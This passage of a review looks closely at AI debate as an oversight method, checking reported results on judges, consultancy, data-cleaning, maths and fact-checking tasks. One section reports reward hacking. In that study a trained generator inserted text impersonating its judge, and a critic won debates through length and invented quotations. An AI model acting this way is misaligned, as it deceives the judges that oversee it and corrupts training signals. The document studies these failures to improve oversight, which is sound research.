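Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, so Elasky and colleagues tested consultancy with two independent consultants on the coding problems. They conclude that the extra consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate. They report differences of +0.021 (p = 0.24) for the stronger Qwen pair and −0.056 (p = 0.003) for the weaker one, without defining them in the main text. The results support their conclusion if these differences are the effect of adding a consultant, because 0.021 is far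 below debate's gain of 0.140, but undermine it if they are debate's lead over two consultants.

In June 2026 the researchers added competition mathematics, with three of the same pairs. These are the macro-F1 scores for all eight combinations:

| Task and generator | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
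| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

They count five of the eight as successes for debate over consultancy, including the first two maths pairs. But in mathematics, consultancy was worse than showing the judge the answer alone, because the generator's speeches made the judge too willing to agree. Compared with showing the answer alone, debate gained about 0.05 for the stronger Qwen pair and nothing for gpt-oss, so most of its apparent benefit in mathematics came from avoiding the harm consultancy caused.

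#### Objections and replies

One objection is that this isn't really debate. The critic may agree with the generator, and it reasons its way to an honest verdict first, so the setup looks more like an elaborate grading system. Debate as a safety method has to work when one side is trying to win with a falsehood. The researchers accept that their version is collaborative. They chose it because forcing models to defend answers they think are wrong makes the comparison with consultancy unfair, and they plan to train models in both collaborative and adversarial versions. The current results don't cover dishonest critics.

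Another objection is that macro-F1 is higher for a judge that accepts and rejects answers in balanced proportions, even if it is guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40, although both have an accuracy of 50%. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it could score lower for this reason alone.

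The researchers replied that accuracy has the opposite bias. If the generator is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They also calculated that, on the code task with the stronger Qwen pair, random judges with the same acceptance rates would have scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. Macro-F1's bias therefore explains only about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain.

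Debate led consultancy in accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both puzzle pairs and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair on code. In mathematics, it led by 5.0 points for gpt-oss and 2.5 for the stronger Qwen pair. The other three leads were between 0.6 and 1.5 points and could be due to chance. The five pairs with the larger leads also did significantly better with debate on *Youden's J*, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. J is zero for any judge that guesses, however often the judge accepts answers.

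These figures resolve the objection about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. For the stronger Qwen pair in mathematics, a gain of 0.155 in macro-F1 corresponds to a gain of only 2.5 points in accuracy.

The small number of pairs is a more lasting problem, which Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the original five pairs either met both conditions, the critic–judge gap and the judge's checking, or met neither, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Since the critic and judge always came from the same family, they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another family would not have had.

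### From better verdicts to better answers

A better-informed judge can improve the final answer if its verdicts decide which answer to keep. Suppose a judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B a 70% chance. After the strongest critique of each, the figures fall to 40% for A and 60% for B. Without a critic the judge picks A, and with one it picks B. In general, the procedure picks the answer a that maximizes

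min over c of J(a, c)

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after reading critique c.

Arcadia Alignment, a research organization, tested an approximation of debate in 2026 on 28 questions. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker model scored them as the judge. On programming problems, choosing the judge's top-scored solution without a critic lowered accuracy, because the judge gave higher scores to convincing but wrong answers. Adding a critic reversed this effect and also helped with formal mathematical proofs.

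Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference, though the experiment had too few questions to rule out a modest effect from better critics. A rebuttal from the generator helped with programming and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. On proofs, giving the generator more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

The same problem appears when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model, because the model can learn to get favorable verdicts without solving the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained such text, and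 its accuracy then fell while its rewards kept rising.

With a critic trained alongside it, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable. Rebuttals had made no difference with the stronger judge, so they may be worth including mainly when the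 judge can't check a critique alone.

### Human judges

Debate was originally meant to help human judges, who bring their own beliefs to it. In Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% for people with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics. AI judges instructed to take on human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

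A team led by the University of Buenos Aires (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aviation. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose a statement, read one exchange and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 conducted the debates, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

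People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. This is good evidence that the debates moved people toward the right answers, but weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. The percentages also imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and for groups that small, the final nine-point difference is little more than one standard error.

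Combining people's judgments helped more than having them talk. A vote that gave more weight to confident people was 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Group discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 62%.

Results for AI judges on the same questions were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
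| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Perfil's *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (2026) reported the study under a headline that gave humans the advantage. People gained more from debate than the AI judges did, but all the AI judges in the table except Gemma were still far more accurate than people afterwards. Those judges probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to tell them.

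Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges false beliefs through their instructions, to make them more like mistaken people. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

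The researchers think their results differ from Khan and colleagues' because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They also suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. That would explain the losses of both Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma, which may be too far below them. It doesn't easily explain why people gained, since the researchers presume they are the furthest below the debaters.

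## Tests on detection and generation tasks

Whether debate helps may depend on the kind of task. After their first experiments, Parmar and colleagues concluded that debate improves detection and harms generation, but they revised this when debate improved results on one generation task almost as much as on detection. Debate may help more with detection because the answer is often a list of separate items, the critic can look up evidence on each one, and a wrong verdict has only one alternative. Or the models may have had more room to improve on some of the detection tasks.

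### The data-cleaning results

Parmar and colleagues compared a lone generator with a generator and critic on three sets of tasks:

- Find the faulty cells in 100 tables of US government data.
- Write a sequence of cleaning steps for a messy table. Claude 4 Sonnet, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1 each did this for 50 tables, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it for 20.
- Answer 200 shorter questions about tables, with 50 each on finding errors, filling in missing values, recognizing records that describe the same thing, and matching columns between tables. Gemini did not take part.

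They scored the cleaning steps by the average share that referred to existing columns. These are the results for the first two sets:

| Model | Finding errors (F1): alone → debate | Cleaning steps: alone → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 → 0.465 | 87.1% → 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 → 0.388 | 79.6% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 → 0.226 | 91.2% → 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 → 0.219 | 80.0% → 64.5% |

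All four models got better at finding errors and worse at writing cleaning steps. The improvements are statistically significant, but none of the losses is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

It is also unclear whether debate made the cleaned tables worse. The researchers compared them with correct tables only for Claude, and the share of matching cells barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.9%. With debate, Claude's perfect scores on the column measure rose from 22 to 28 out of 50, but its complete failures also rose from zero to two.

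Gemini's results mostly reflect the format of its output. When it looked for errors without debate, 87 of its 100 lists scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read them. With stricter instructions about format, its F1 rose to 0.374, almost as high as with debate. Failed outputs also explain why Gemini scored lower with debate on cleaning steps. It failed on six of the 20 tables with debate, compared with three without. On the tables where it produced a usable answer, it averaged about 95% with debate and 94% without.

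None of the differences on the shorter questions was significant for Claude. The largest was in filling in missing values, where its accuracy fell from 76% to 64%. Debate changed seven right answers to wrong ones and corrected one wrong answer. The generator started with 38 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so the corruption rate was 18% and the correction rate was 8%. At these rates, debate would break even at a generator accuracy of about 31%, far below the actual 76%.

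Eight changed answers are not much evidence, though. If a change were equally likely to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. In a later run with 200 questions, the standard adversarial critic lowered accuracy by only 2 points. In *MADIAVE*, debate slightly improved accuracy on the related task of inferring product attributes from listings.

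### Voting on lists of errors

Claude's improvement in finding errors is much better evidence. Debate did better on 80 of the 100 tables and worse on 11. Parmar and colleagues tested whether extra samples could explain this by having Claude produce three or five lists independently and keeping the cells that appeared on most of them.

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
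| Single list | 0.191 | 27.9% | 17.2% | 4,539 |
| Vote over three lists | 0.178 | 29.1% | 14.9% | 7,485 |
| Vote over five lists | 0.176 | 26.8% | 15.8% | 12,519 |
| Debate | 0.465 | 68.5% | 44.1% | 28,558 |

This is some of the strongest evidence against the view that debate's gains come from sampling. The vote over five lists used less than half as many tokens as debate, and the same number of tokens would have allowed about eleven lists. But going from three lists to five brought no improvement, so six more would probably not have matched debate.

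However, a majority vote is a poor way to combine lists that miss most of the errors. If each of five independent lists has a 30% chance of including a particular faulty cell, the cell has a 16% chance of appearing on at least three lists and an 83% chance of appearing on at least one. A lower threshold, such as two lists, would find more errors but also include more false entries. Parmar and colleagues found that the lists overlapped heavily and tended to miss the same cells, which limits how many more errors a lower threshold could find.

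The paper attributes debate's success to the critic removing cells that weren't faulty from the generator's list. This fits the rise in precision but can't explain why recall more than doubled, because removing entries doesn't find more errors. The generator must also have added faulty cells that it had missed. A useful further control would be to have one model check the table again and add to its list without a critic.

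### Separating detection from ease of checking

In the first round, the detection tasks were also the easiest to check. Parmar and colleagues therefore added four more tasks on the same 100 tables. Claude did these tasks both alone and with a critic. *Profiling* here means describing the data in a table.

| Task | Type | Can the critic check each item? | Alone → debate | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
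| Locate an error, one answer | Detection | Yes | 67.2% → 67.4% | 0.00 |
| Repair many cells | Generation | Yes | F1 0.206 → 0.467 | +0.93 |
| Profile a table, one answer | Generation | No | 92.0% → 77.0% | −0.42 |
| Profile a table, many answers | Generation | No | F1 0.537 → 0.519 | −0.07 |

Debate raised the score for repairing cells by 26 points, even though repair is a generation task. Locating an error did not improve, despite being a detection task. The researchers concluded that debate helps when a task has many items and the critic can check each one against the table. Results with Qwen3 followed a similar pattern, with a gain of 10 points on repairs and losses of 1 to 7 points on the other three tasks.

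Debate may have improved repair mainly by helping to find faulty cells, while adding little to the choice of new values. A model has to find a faulty cell before it can repair it, and the repair scores are almost the same as those for finding errors (0.191 to 0.465). Giving the model a list of the faulty cells and asking only for corrections would separate the two effects. Filling in missing values is close to such a test, since the model already knows which cell is empty, and debate did not improve results there.

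Finding errors and repairing them, the two tasks with large gains, both started from an F1 of about 0.2. Every other task in the study started above 0.5, so the experiment can't show how much of the gains came from answers being easy to check and how much from low scores having more room to improve.

### A score based on the task description

To predict the effect of debate on a new task, Parmar and colleagues devised a score called PIV, which seems to stand for "per-item verifiability". A task gets one point for each of these properties:

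- It requires several independent outputs.
- Someone can check each output by looking up cells in the source table.
- Each output has a small set of possible answers.

Dividing the total by three gives a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 predicts that debate won't do harm. Finding faulty cells has all three properties and scores 1. Repairing them has only two, because the new value could be almost anything, and scores 0.67. Filling in a single missing value has none of the properties and scores 0.

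The score correctly indicated whether debate would help or hurt on all nine tasks where it made a difference. Anyone can calculate it without running a debate, which makes it more practical than a condition that requires the critic's accuracy. But the researchers designed the score after seeing all ten results, including the repair result that made them give up the simpler rule, and a score designed that way will usually fit well. A better test would use tasks that played no part in its design.

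They also report that the task with the higher score had the larger effect in 43 of 45 pairs. This can't be literally true, because the ten tasks share only four possible scores, so at least eight pairs must be tied. They apparently counted ties as successes.

### Did the condition predict every result?

Parmar and colleagues claim that the debate benefit condition, which compares expected repairs with expected damage, correctly predicted debate's effect on all nine types of task. However, their table has ten rows. The extra one appears to be locating an error, where debate had no effect.

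The condition needs a number for the critic's accuracy, but the researchers mostly labeled it "high" or "low" according to the task. Their values for baseline accuracy and repair probability are enough to calculate how accurate the critic would have to be for debate to help:

| Task | Baseline (p_g) | Repair probability (p_r) | Critic accuracy needed | Label for critic | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
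| Finding faulty cells | 0.19 | 1 | 19% | High | +1.00 |
| Repairing cells | 0.21 | 0.5 | 35% | High | +0.93 |
| Locating an error | 0.67 | 1 | 67% | High | 0.00 |
| Error questions | 0.82 | 1 | 82% | High | +0.05 |
| Matching records | 0.98 | 1 | 98% | High | +0.20 |
| Profiling, many answers | 0.54 | 0.2 | 85% | Low | −0.07 |
| Missing values | 0.76 | 0.2 | 94% | Low | −0.26 |
| Cleaning steps | 0.87 | 0.2 | 97% | Low | −0.06 |
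| Profiling, one answer | 0.92 | 0.2 | 98% | Low | −0.42 |
| Matching columns | 0.97 | 0.4 | 99% | Low | −0.11 |

In most rows, the labels barely affect the prediction. Almost any critic would be accurate enough for the first two tasks, and very few would be for the last four. If every critic were 75% accurate on every task, the condition would still predict seven of the nine non-zero effects correctly. It would be wrong about error questions and matching records, where debate raised the score by two points on 50 questions. In the later run, the standard critic lowered the score on error questions by two points, so the direction of that effect is uncertain.

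The result for locating an error looks more like a failed prediction. With a baseline of 67% and a critic that was right 80% of the time, debate should have added 0.33 × 0.8 − 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The researchers call the expected benefit marginal because there is only one item per task, but in their formula the number of items scales the total effect, not the gain per item. A gain of zero implies that the critic was right only about 67% of the time, which is hard to call high.

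The baselines also don't all measure the same thing. The 0.19 for finding faulty cells is an F1 score, but the condition requires the share of items that are already right. If every cell in a table is an item, that share is probably above 90%, because most cells are correct and the model doesn't list them as faulty. The critic would then have to be extremely accurate. If only the listed cells are items, the baseline is the 28% precision, but the condition then doesn't count the errors that debate added to the list.

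One check did use numbers for the critic. For finding faulty cells, the researchers took the precision of the debate's final lists, 68.5%, as the critic's accuracy. They counted the prediction as confirmed because this exceeded the single model's precision of 27.9%, but that comparison only restates the result that debate raised precision. For cleaning steps, they used the share of critic-suggested steps that addressed real problems, 48.1%. This is a separate measurement, and it suggests that the critic's advice was poor, but it doesn't measure how often the critic approved good steps.

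The condition is still a sensible way to think about gains and losses. These results are consistent with it but barely test it, because the researchers didn't measure the quantity that distinguishes it from a simple rule about how much room there is to improve.

### The 19 published comparisons

Parmar and colleagues also applied the condition to 19 comparisons from eight earlier papers. They report no false positives, meaning that debate never did harm where they predicted a benefit. They print ten of the 19 and refer to an appendix for the full table, but the appendix doesn't contain it. They predicted that debate would help in eight of the ten, and it did. They predicted harm or no effect in the other two, and the results were mixed.

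The researchers labeled critic accuracy after the results were public, and some labels are hard to justify from the task alone. Translation, for example, is labeled "high", although a critic can't look up whether a translation is good. Most of the eight successes also come from papers that introduced the method they tested, and such papers rarely report that their method made results worse.

Several of the comparisons don't involve a critic correcting a generator, and one has no debate at all:

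- In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a program, run tests, reflect on any failures in writing and try again. This solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 80% for GPT-4. There was no opponent, so the result shows that feedback from tests is useful, not that debate is.
- Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Debate*, had models argue about where a software fault lay and how to fix it. The system wrote the fix afterwards. It resolved 41.4% of the issues, against 38.8% for the best rival method with the same model. Parmar and colleagues credit automatic tests for this success, but the debate finished before there was any fix to test.
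- *ReConcile* used a round-table discussion among different models and treated multi-agent debate as a rival method. When both methods received the same examples of convincing explanations, the discussion still scored 7.8 points higher than debate.
- Khan and colleagues' debates informed a judge who couldn't see the text. There was no generator whose right answers a critic could break.

The remaining successes are closer to ordinary debate, but they were measured against a single answer. Du and colleagues' gains on arithmetic and GSM8K were smaller when they compared debate with a vote. Their debaters also had no calculator, so a computer's ability to check arithmetic doesn't show that the models checked it well.

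### Opposite results on the same tasks

Whether debate helps depends on more than the kind of task. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), different forms of debate often had different effects on the same questions. Standard peer debate beat single-model methods on most of the datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, a more adversarial version averaged 38.2% on seven sets of mathematics, science, medical and general-knowledge questions, compared with 51.0% for a direct answer.

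Mathematics fits the claim particularly poorly, because its answers are easy to check but debate doesn't reliably improve them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debate between copies of one model on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school problems with larger and more unusual ones, and on difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Debate lowered performance, and models did better when they corrected their own answers in isolation.

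The instructions given to debaters can matter a lot on medical questions. Parmar and colleagues predicted that debate would do harm or have no effect on these questions because a critic without medical sources can't easily verify an answer. But Smit and colleagues found in *Should we be going MAD?* that telling debaters to agree more often improved one form of debate by about 15% and another by about 5%, on the same 376 medical questions and with the same evidence available.

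Debate can do best on questions whose answers can't be looked up. *When Debate Helps* compared debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B with a vote over 20 answers, using the same computing budget for both. Debate averaged 74.8% across eight subjects, compared with 71.6% for the vote. Most of that lead came from 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Across the other seven subjects, debate led by only 0.8 points.

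Models do not necessarily abandon their answers when evidence is lacking. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. Some instructions were to be friendly, and others were to challenge one another. By the end, models had kept their original choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A critic with nothing to check may raise bad objections, but these do harm only if the generator accepts them.

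Parmar and colleagues also cite Hangfan Zhang and colleagues' *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) for the claim that the structure of the task matters more than the models or prompts. But that paper calls for mixed teams of models, which fits poorly with the claim. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) seems closer to the evidence. It lists the type and complexity of the task as one influence alongside the models' abilities, their diversity and social pressure between them.

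### Checking answers to competition problems

Independent studies support the narrower claim that debate can improve detection. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition math problems. Each problem had one correct answer and two or three wrong ones, and the system had to accept or reject each answer.

The baseline was a single verdict from GPT-5.2. In the debate, five copies of the same model had different jobs, such as solving the problem independently, checking whether a theorem applied, or testing special cases. They exchanged objections for up to five rounds. The system accepted an answer only if at least three of them explicitly found evidence for it, so a failure to find a mistake was not enough. These are the averages over three runs:

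| Measure | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of accepted answers | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every answer judged correctly, out of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Debate accepted fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones, so the improvement didn't come only from stricter judging. It still rejected over a third of the right answers, sometimes because the solution was too hard to check and sometimes because a participant raised a false mathematical objection.

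Debate used up to 25 model calls for each answer and the single judge used one, but the study doesn't include a vote with the same number of calls as debate. The single judge accepted 18% of the wrong answers. If five such judges made independent errors and an answer needed three votes, they would accept roughly 4% of the wrong answers, or about six of the 137. They would still reject about 27 of the 58 right answers. Voting could therefore explain much of the fall in wrong acceptances but little of the fall in wrong rejections. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so an actual vote would probably accept more than six wrong answers.

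*When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues) reports the same main figures as *VeRA* for 195 answers to 58 problems and shares several authors with it, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Sun, Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the acceptance rule and the participants' roles. After allowing for repeated checking, the rule and the roles accounted for most of the remaining drop in wrong acceptances. A vote could use both without any exchange of arguments.

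Checking a critic's objections can improve detection further. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that debate caught 71.2% of wrong solutions in one test set when the system had to accept every correct solution. A second stage that checked the errors raised in the debate increased this to 80.8%. But the same second stage improved another checking method from 0% to 92.6%, so debate was not the best source of objections.

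### Checking factual claims

Fact-checking tests more directly whether evidence matters, because researchers can keep the claims the same and change the evidence the models are given. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Debating Truth* with 500 claims that human fact-checkers had already assessed. One debater defended each claim and another attacked it. A moderator then chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence.

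The models received the human fact-checkers' evidence, evidence from an automatic search, or none. He and colleagues compared debate with a single verdict, a vote among three models and a cooperative conversation between two. These are the accuracies before any special training:

| Model | Evidence | Single | Vote | Cooperation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fact-checkers' | 64.2% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
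| GPT-4o | Search | 52.2% | 54.4% | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o | None | 34.4% | 47.6% | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fact-checkers' | 61.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Search | 45.6% | 40.2% | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 25.8% | 29.2% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

The results with GPT-4o as moderator fit the idea that debate needs evidence. Debate beat the vote by 4.6 points with the best evidence and by 3.0 with search results, but lost by 6.0 without any evidence. With Llama as moderator, the pattern reversed, and the largest gain came without evidence. This may be because the debaters were GPT-4o-mini in both cases. Llama is probably the weaker model, so the debaters could provide information it lacked.

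Debate used about 8,900 tokens per claim and the vote about 6,600, so a vote among four models would have used about as many tokens as debate. Having the models argue against each other seems to have added little for GPT-4o, since cooperation scored within one point of debate in every condition. With 500 claims, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Debate also introduced a bias toward neutral verdicts. A neutral verdict was correct for the claim that the premier of the Australian state of Victoria had sold water rights to China, because the evidence didn't settle the matter. The single model and the vote both judged the claim false, while the moderator answered that there was not enough evidence because neither debater had shown whether a sale took place. But the untrained Llama moderator often gave neutral verdicts when the evidence was sufficient. It wrongly reported conflicting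 evidence at a rate of 26.2%, compared with 12.6% for the single model.

Training the moderator on simulated debates reduced that rate to 1.5%. It also raised accuracy with the fact-checkers' evidence to 83.4%, compared with 80.4% for a single model trained on the same task. Most of the improvement over the untrained debate therefore came from training, and debate added about three points.

### An experiment that could settle the question

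A decisive experiment would vary the kind of task and the available evidence separately, while keeping the baseline the same. For example, each table could have a column of postcodes and a column of cities. The model would either judge whether a given city is right (detection) or supply the city itself (generation). Only half of the tables would contain another row with the same postcode and its correct city, where the critic could look up the answer.

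The baseline would normally be higher when the answer is easy to look up. To keep the baselines equal, the researchers could collect many of the generator's initial answers and, for each version, select a set in which 60% are right. They would measure the critic's error-detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the repair probability on some of the items, then publish a forecast before running debates on the rest. If the benefit of debate depends on evidence, debate should help in both versions with the extra row and in neither without it. If it depends on detection, removing the row should make little difference. If it depends only on headroom, all four combinations should give similar results.

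Tests should also compare debate with a vote that uses the same number of tokens. *When Debate Helps* provides a way to count the difference. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On 15 of the others, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted, and on the last 15 no model had it. If debate gets six of the outvoted questions and two of the last 15 right, but gets five of the original 70 wrong, it beats the vote by three questions.

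Such an experiment would need far more than 50 questions per task. If debate changed 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, reliably detecting that five-point gain would take about 460 questions for each combination.

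## How much room the single model's answer leaves

Claude's two large gains from debate both came on tasks where it scored about 0.2 on its own. If a low score is enough for debate to help, a developer could ignore the critic and decide whether to use debate based on the generator's baseline accuracy.

The more accurate the single model already is, the less debate can gain and the more right answers it can spoil. If the critic never objects to a right answer, the gain shrinks toward zero as the baseline approaches 100%, but accuracy never falls. Objections to right answers can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose a generator is right 95 times in 100, and a critic gets three of the five errors repaired. Accuracy rises by 3 points if the critic leaves the right answers alone, but falls by 6.5 points if it also talks the generator out of 10% of them.

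In Parmar and colleagues' tests, Claude matched 49 of 50 pairs of records correctly alone and all 50 with debate, so debate turned none of its right answers wrong. On another task, describing a table in one answer, its accuracy fell from 92% to 77% with debate, so debate must have turned at least 15 of every 92 right answers wrong, or 16%. Debate might also turn up to about 6% of right answers wrong in record matching, since a rate that low could go unnoticed in 49 answers.

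Debate results can also differ when the baseline is the same. Qwen3 alone scored 90.7% at writing cleaning steps for 47 tables. It scored 79.3% with a critic that only read the table and 93.0% with a critic that could run code on it. Neither change from the baseline is statistically significant, but the baseline can't explain the gap of almost 14 points between the two critics.

### Easy and hard tables within one task

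Tasks differ in more than their baselines, so it helps to compare easy and hard cases of the same task. Parmar and colleagues did this for cleaning steps. Debate lowered the score by 6.3 points where the generator alone scored at least 95%, and raised it by 3.2 points where the generator alone scored below 60%. Across 100 tables, the correlation between the generator's score without debate and the change with debate was −0.249 (p = 0.013). The researchers attribute this to the critic having more to damage when the steps are better.

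The correlation is weak: the baseline accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the change. It could also come from *regression to the mean*. Suppose a model scores either 100% or 80% on each table, with equal probability, and runs twice with no critic. The tables that scored 100% the first time will average 90% the second time, and so will those that scored 80%. The tables that looked easy will seem to get worse and those that looked hard will seem to get better, although nothing has changed.

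If debate has no effect and both scores contain the same amount of chance variation, the expected correlation is

−√((1 − R) / 2)

where R is the *reliability* of the single model's score, meaning the share of its variation between tables that isn't due to chance. A reliability of 0.88 gives −0.249. Chance therefore has to account for only about 12% of the variation to produce the whole correlation, or about 19% if debate's scores contain twice as much chance variance.

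It is hard to know whether the scores were that noisy. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes answers nearly repeatable. But the debating generator had a slightly different prompt from the lone one, so it may not have started with the same steps. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared 54 pairs of runs in which teams of coding models had identical prompts. The paired results were close when the task dictated how the team had to work together, and much further apart otherwise.

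Regression to the mean can't explain a change in the overall average, because chance rises and falls cancel out. The adversarial critic lowered the average over 100 tables by 6.7 points, so some of the harm is probably real. But that drop is slightly larger than the loss on the nearly perfect tables. If those tables and the hard ones are typical of the 100, the tables in between lost the most, which doesn't fit the idea that harm grows steadily with the baseline. A better test would run the generator alone twice, sort the tables by the first score and use the second as the baseline for measuring the change.

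### A threshold at 45%

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim about baselines, that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. *Agents* here are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, described an earlier version of the study with 180 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The current version has 260, including software and command-line tasks, and the threshold is still about 45%.

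Only the "decentralized" team, one of four team structures, closely resembles debate. Its three agents work on the task and exchange results over three rounds before settling on an answer. A "centralized" team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work, and a "hybrid" team also lets the other agents message each other. In an "independent" team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without a vote. None of the teams has a critic whose only job is to object.

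Team performance ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70.0% worse. These are relative changes, and neither extreme came from the debating team. The centralized team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0% on crafting tasks in the game Minecraft. These are the averages for the debating team, in order of baseline:

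| Task | Single agent | Debating team |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | 33.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |

In these results, the single model's score is a poor predictor of whether debate helps. The model scored almost the same on command-line tasks and financial analysis, but debate improved only financial analysis. Its highest score was on office tasks, where debate helped slightly. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether agents can divide the work. One agent can research a company's filings while another reads the news, but crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and discussing those steps uses up a limited budget.

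#### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is roughly

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at b = 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45%. But single agents averaged 46.6%, so a point above the average should be slightly higher than that. The first number is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Those limits alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

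The second number, 0.236, makes the benefit shrink as the baseline rises. It is not statistically significant after correcting for the many terms tested (p = 0.084) or after accounting for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the p-values they cite are for a different term, which shows that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. That is unsurprising and doesn't imply a threshold.

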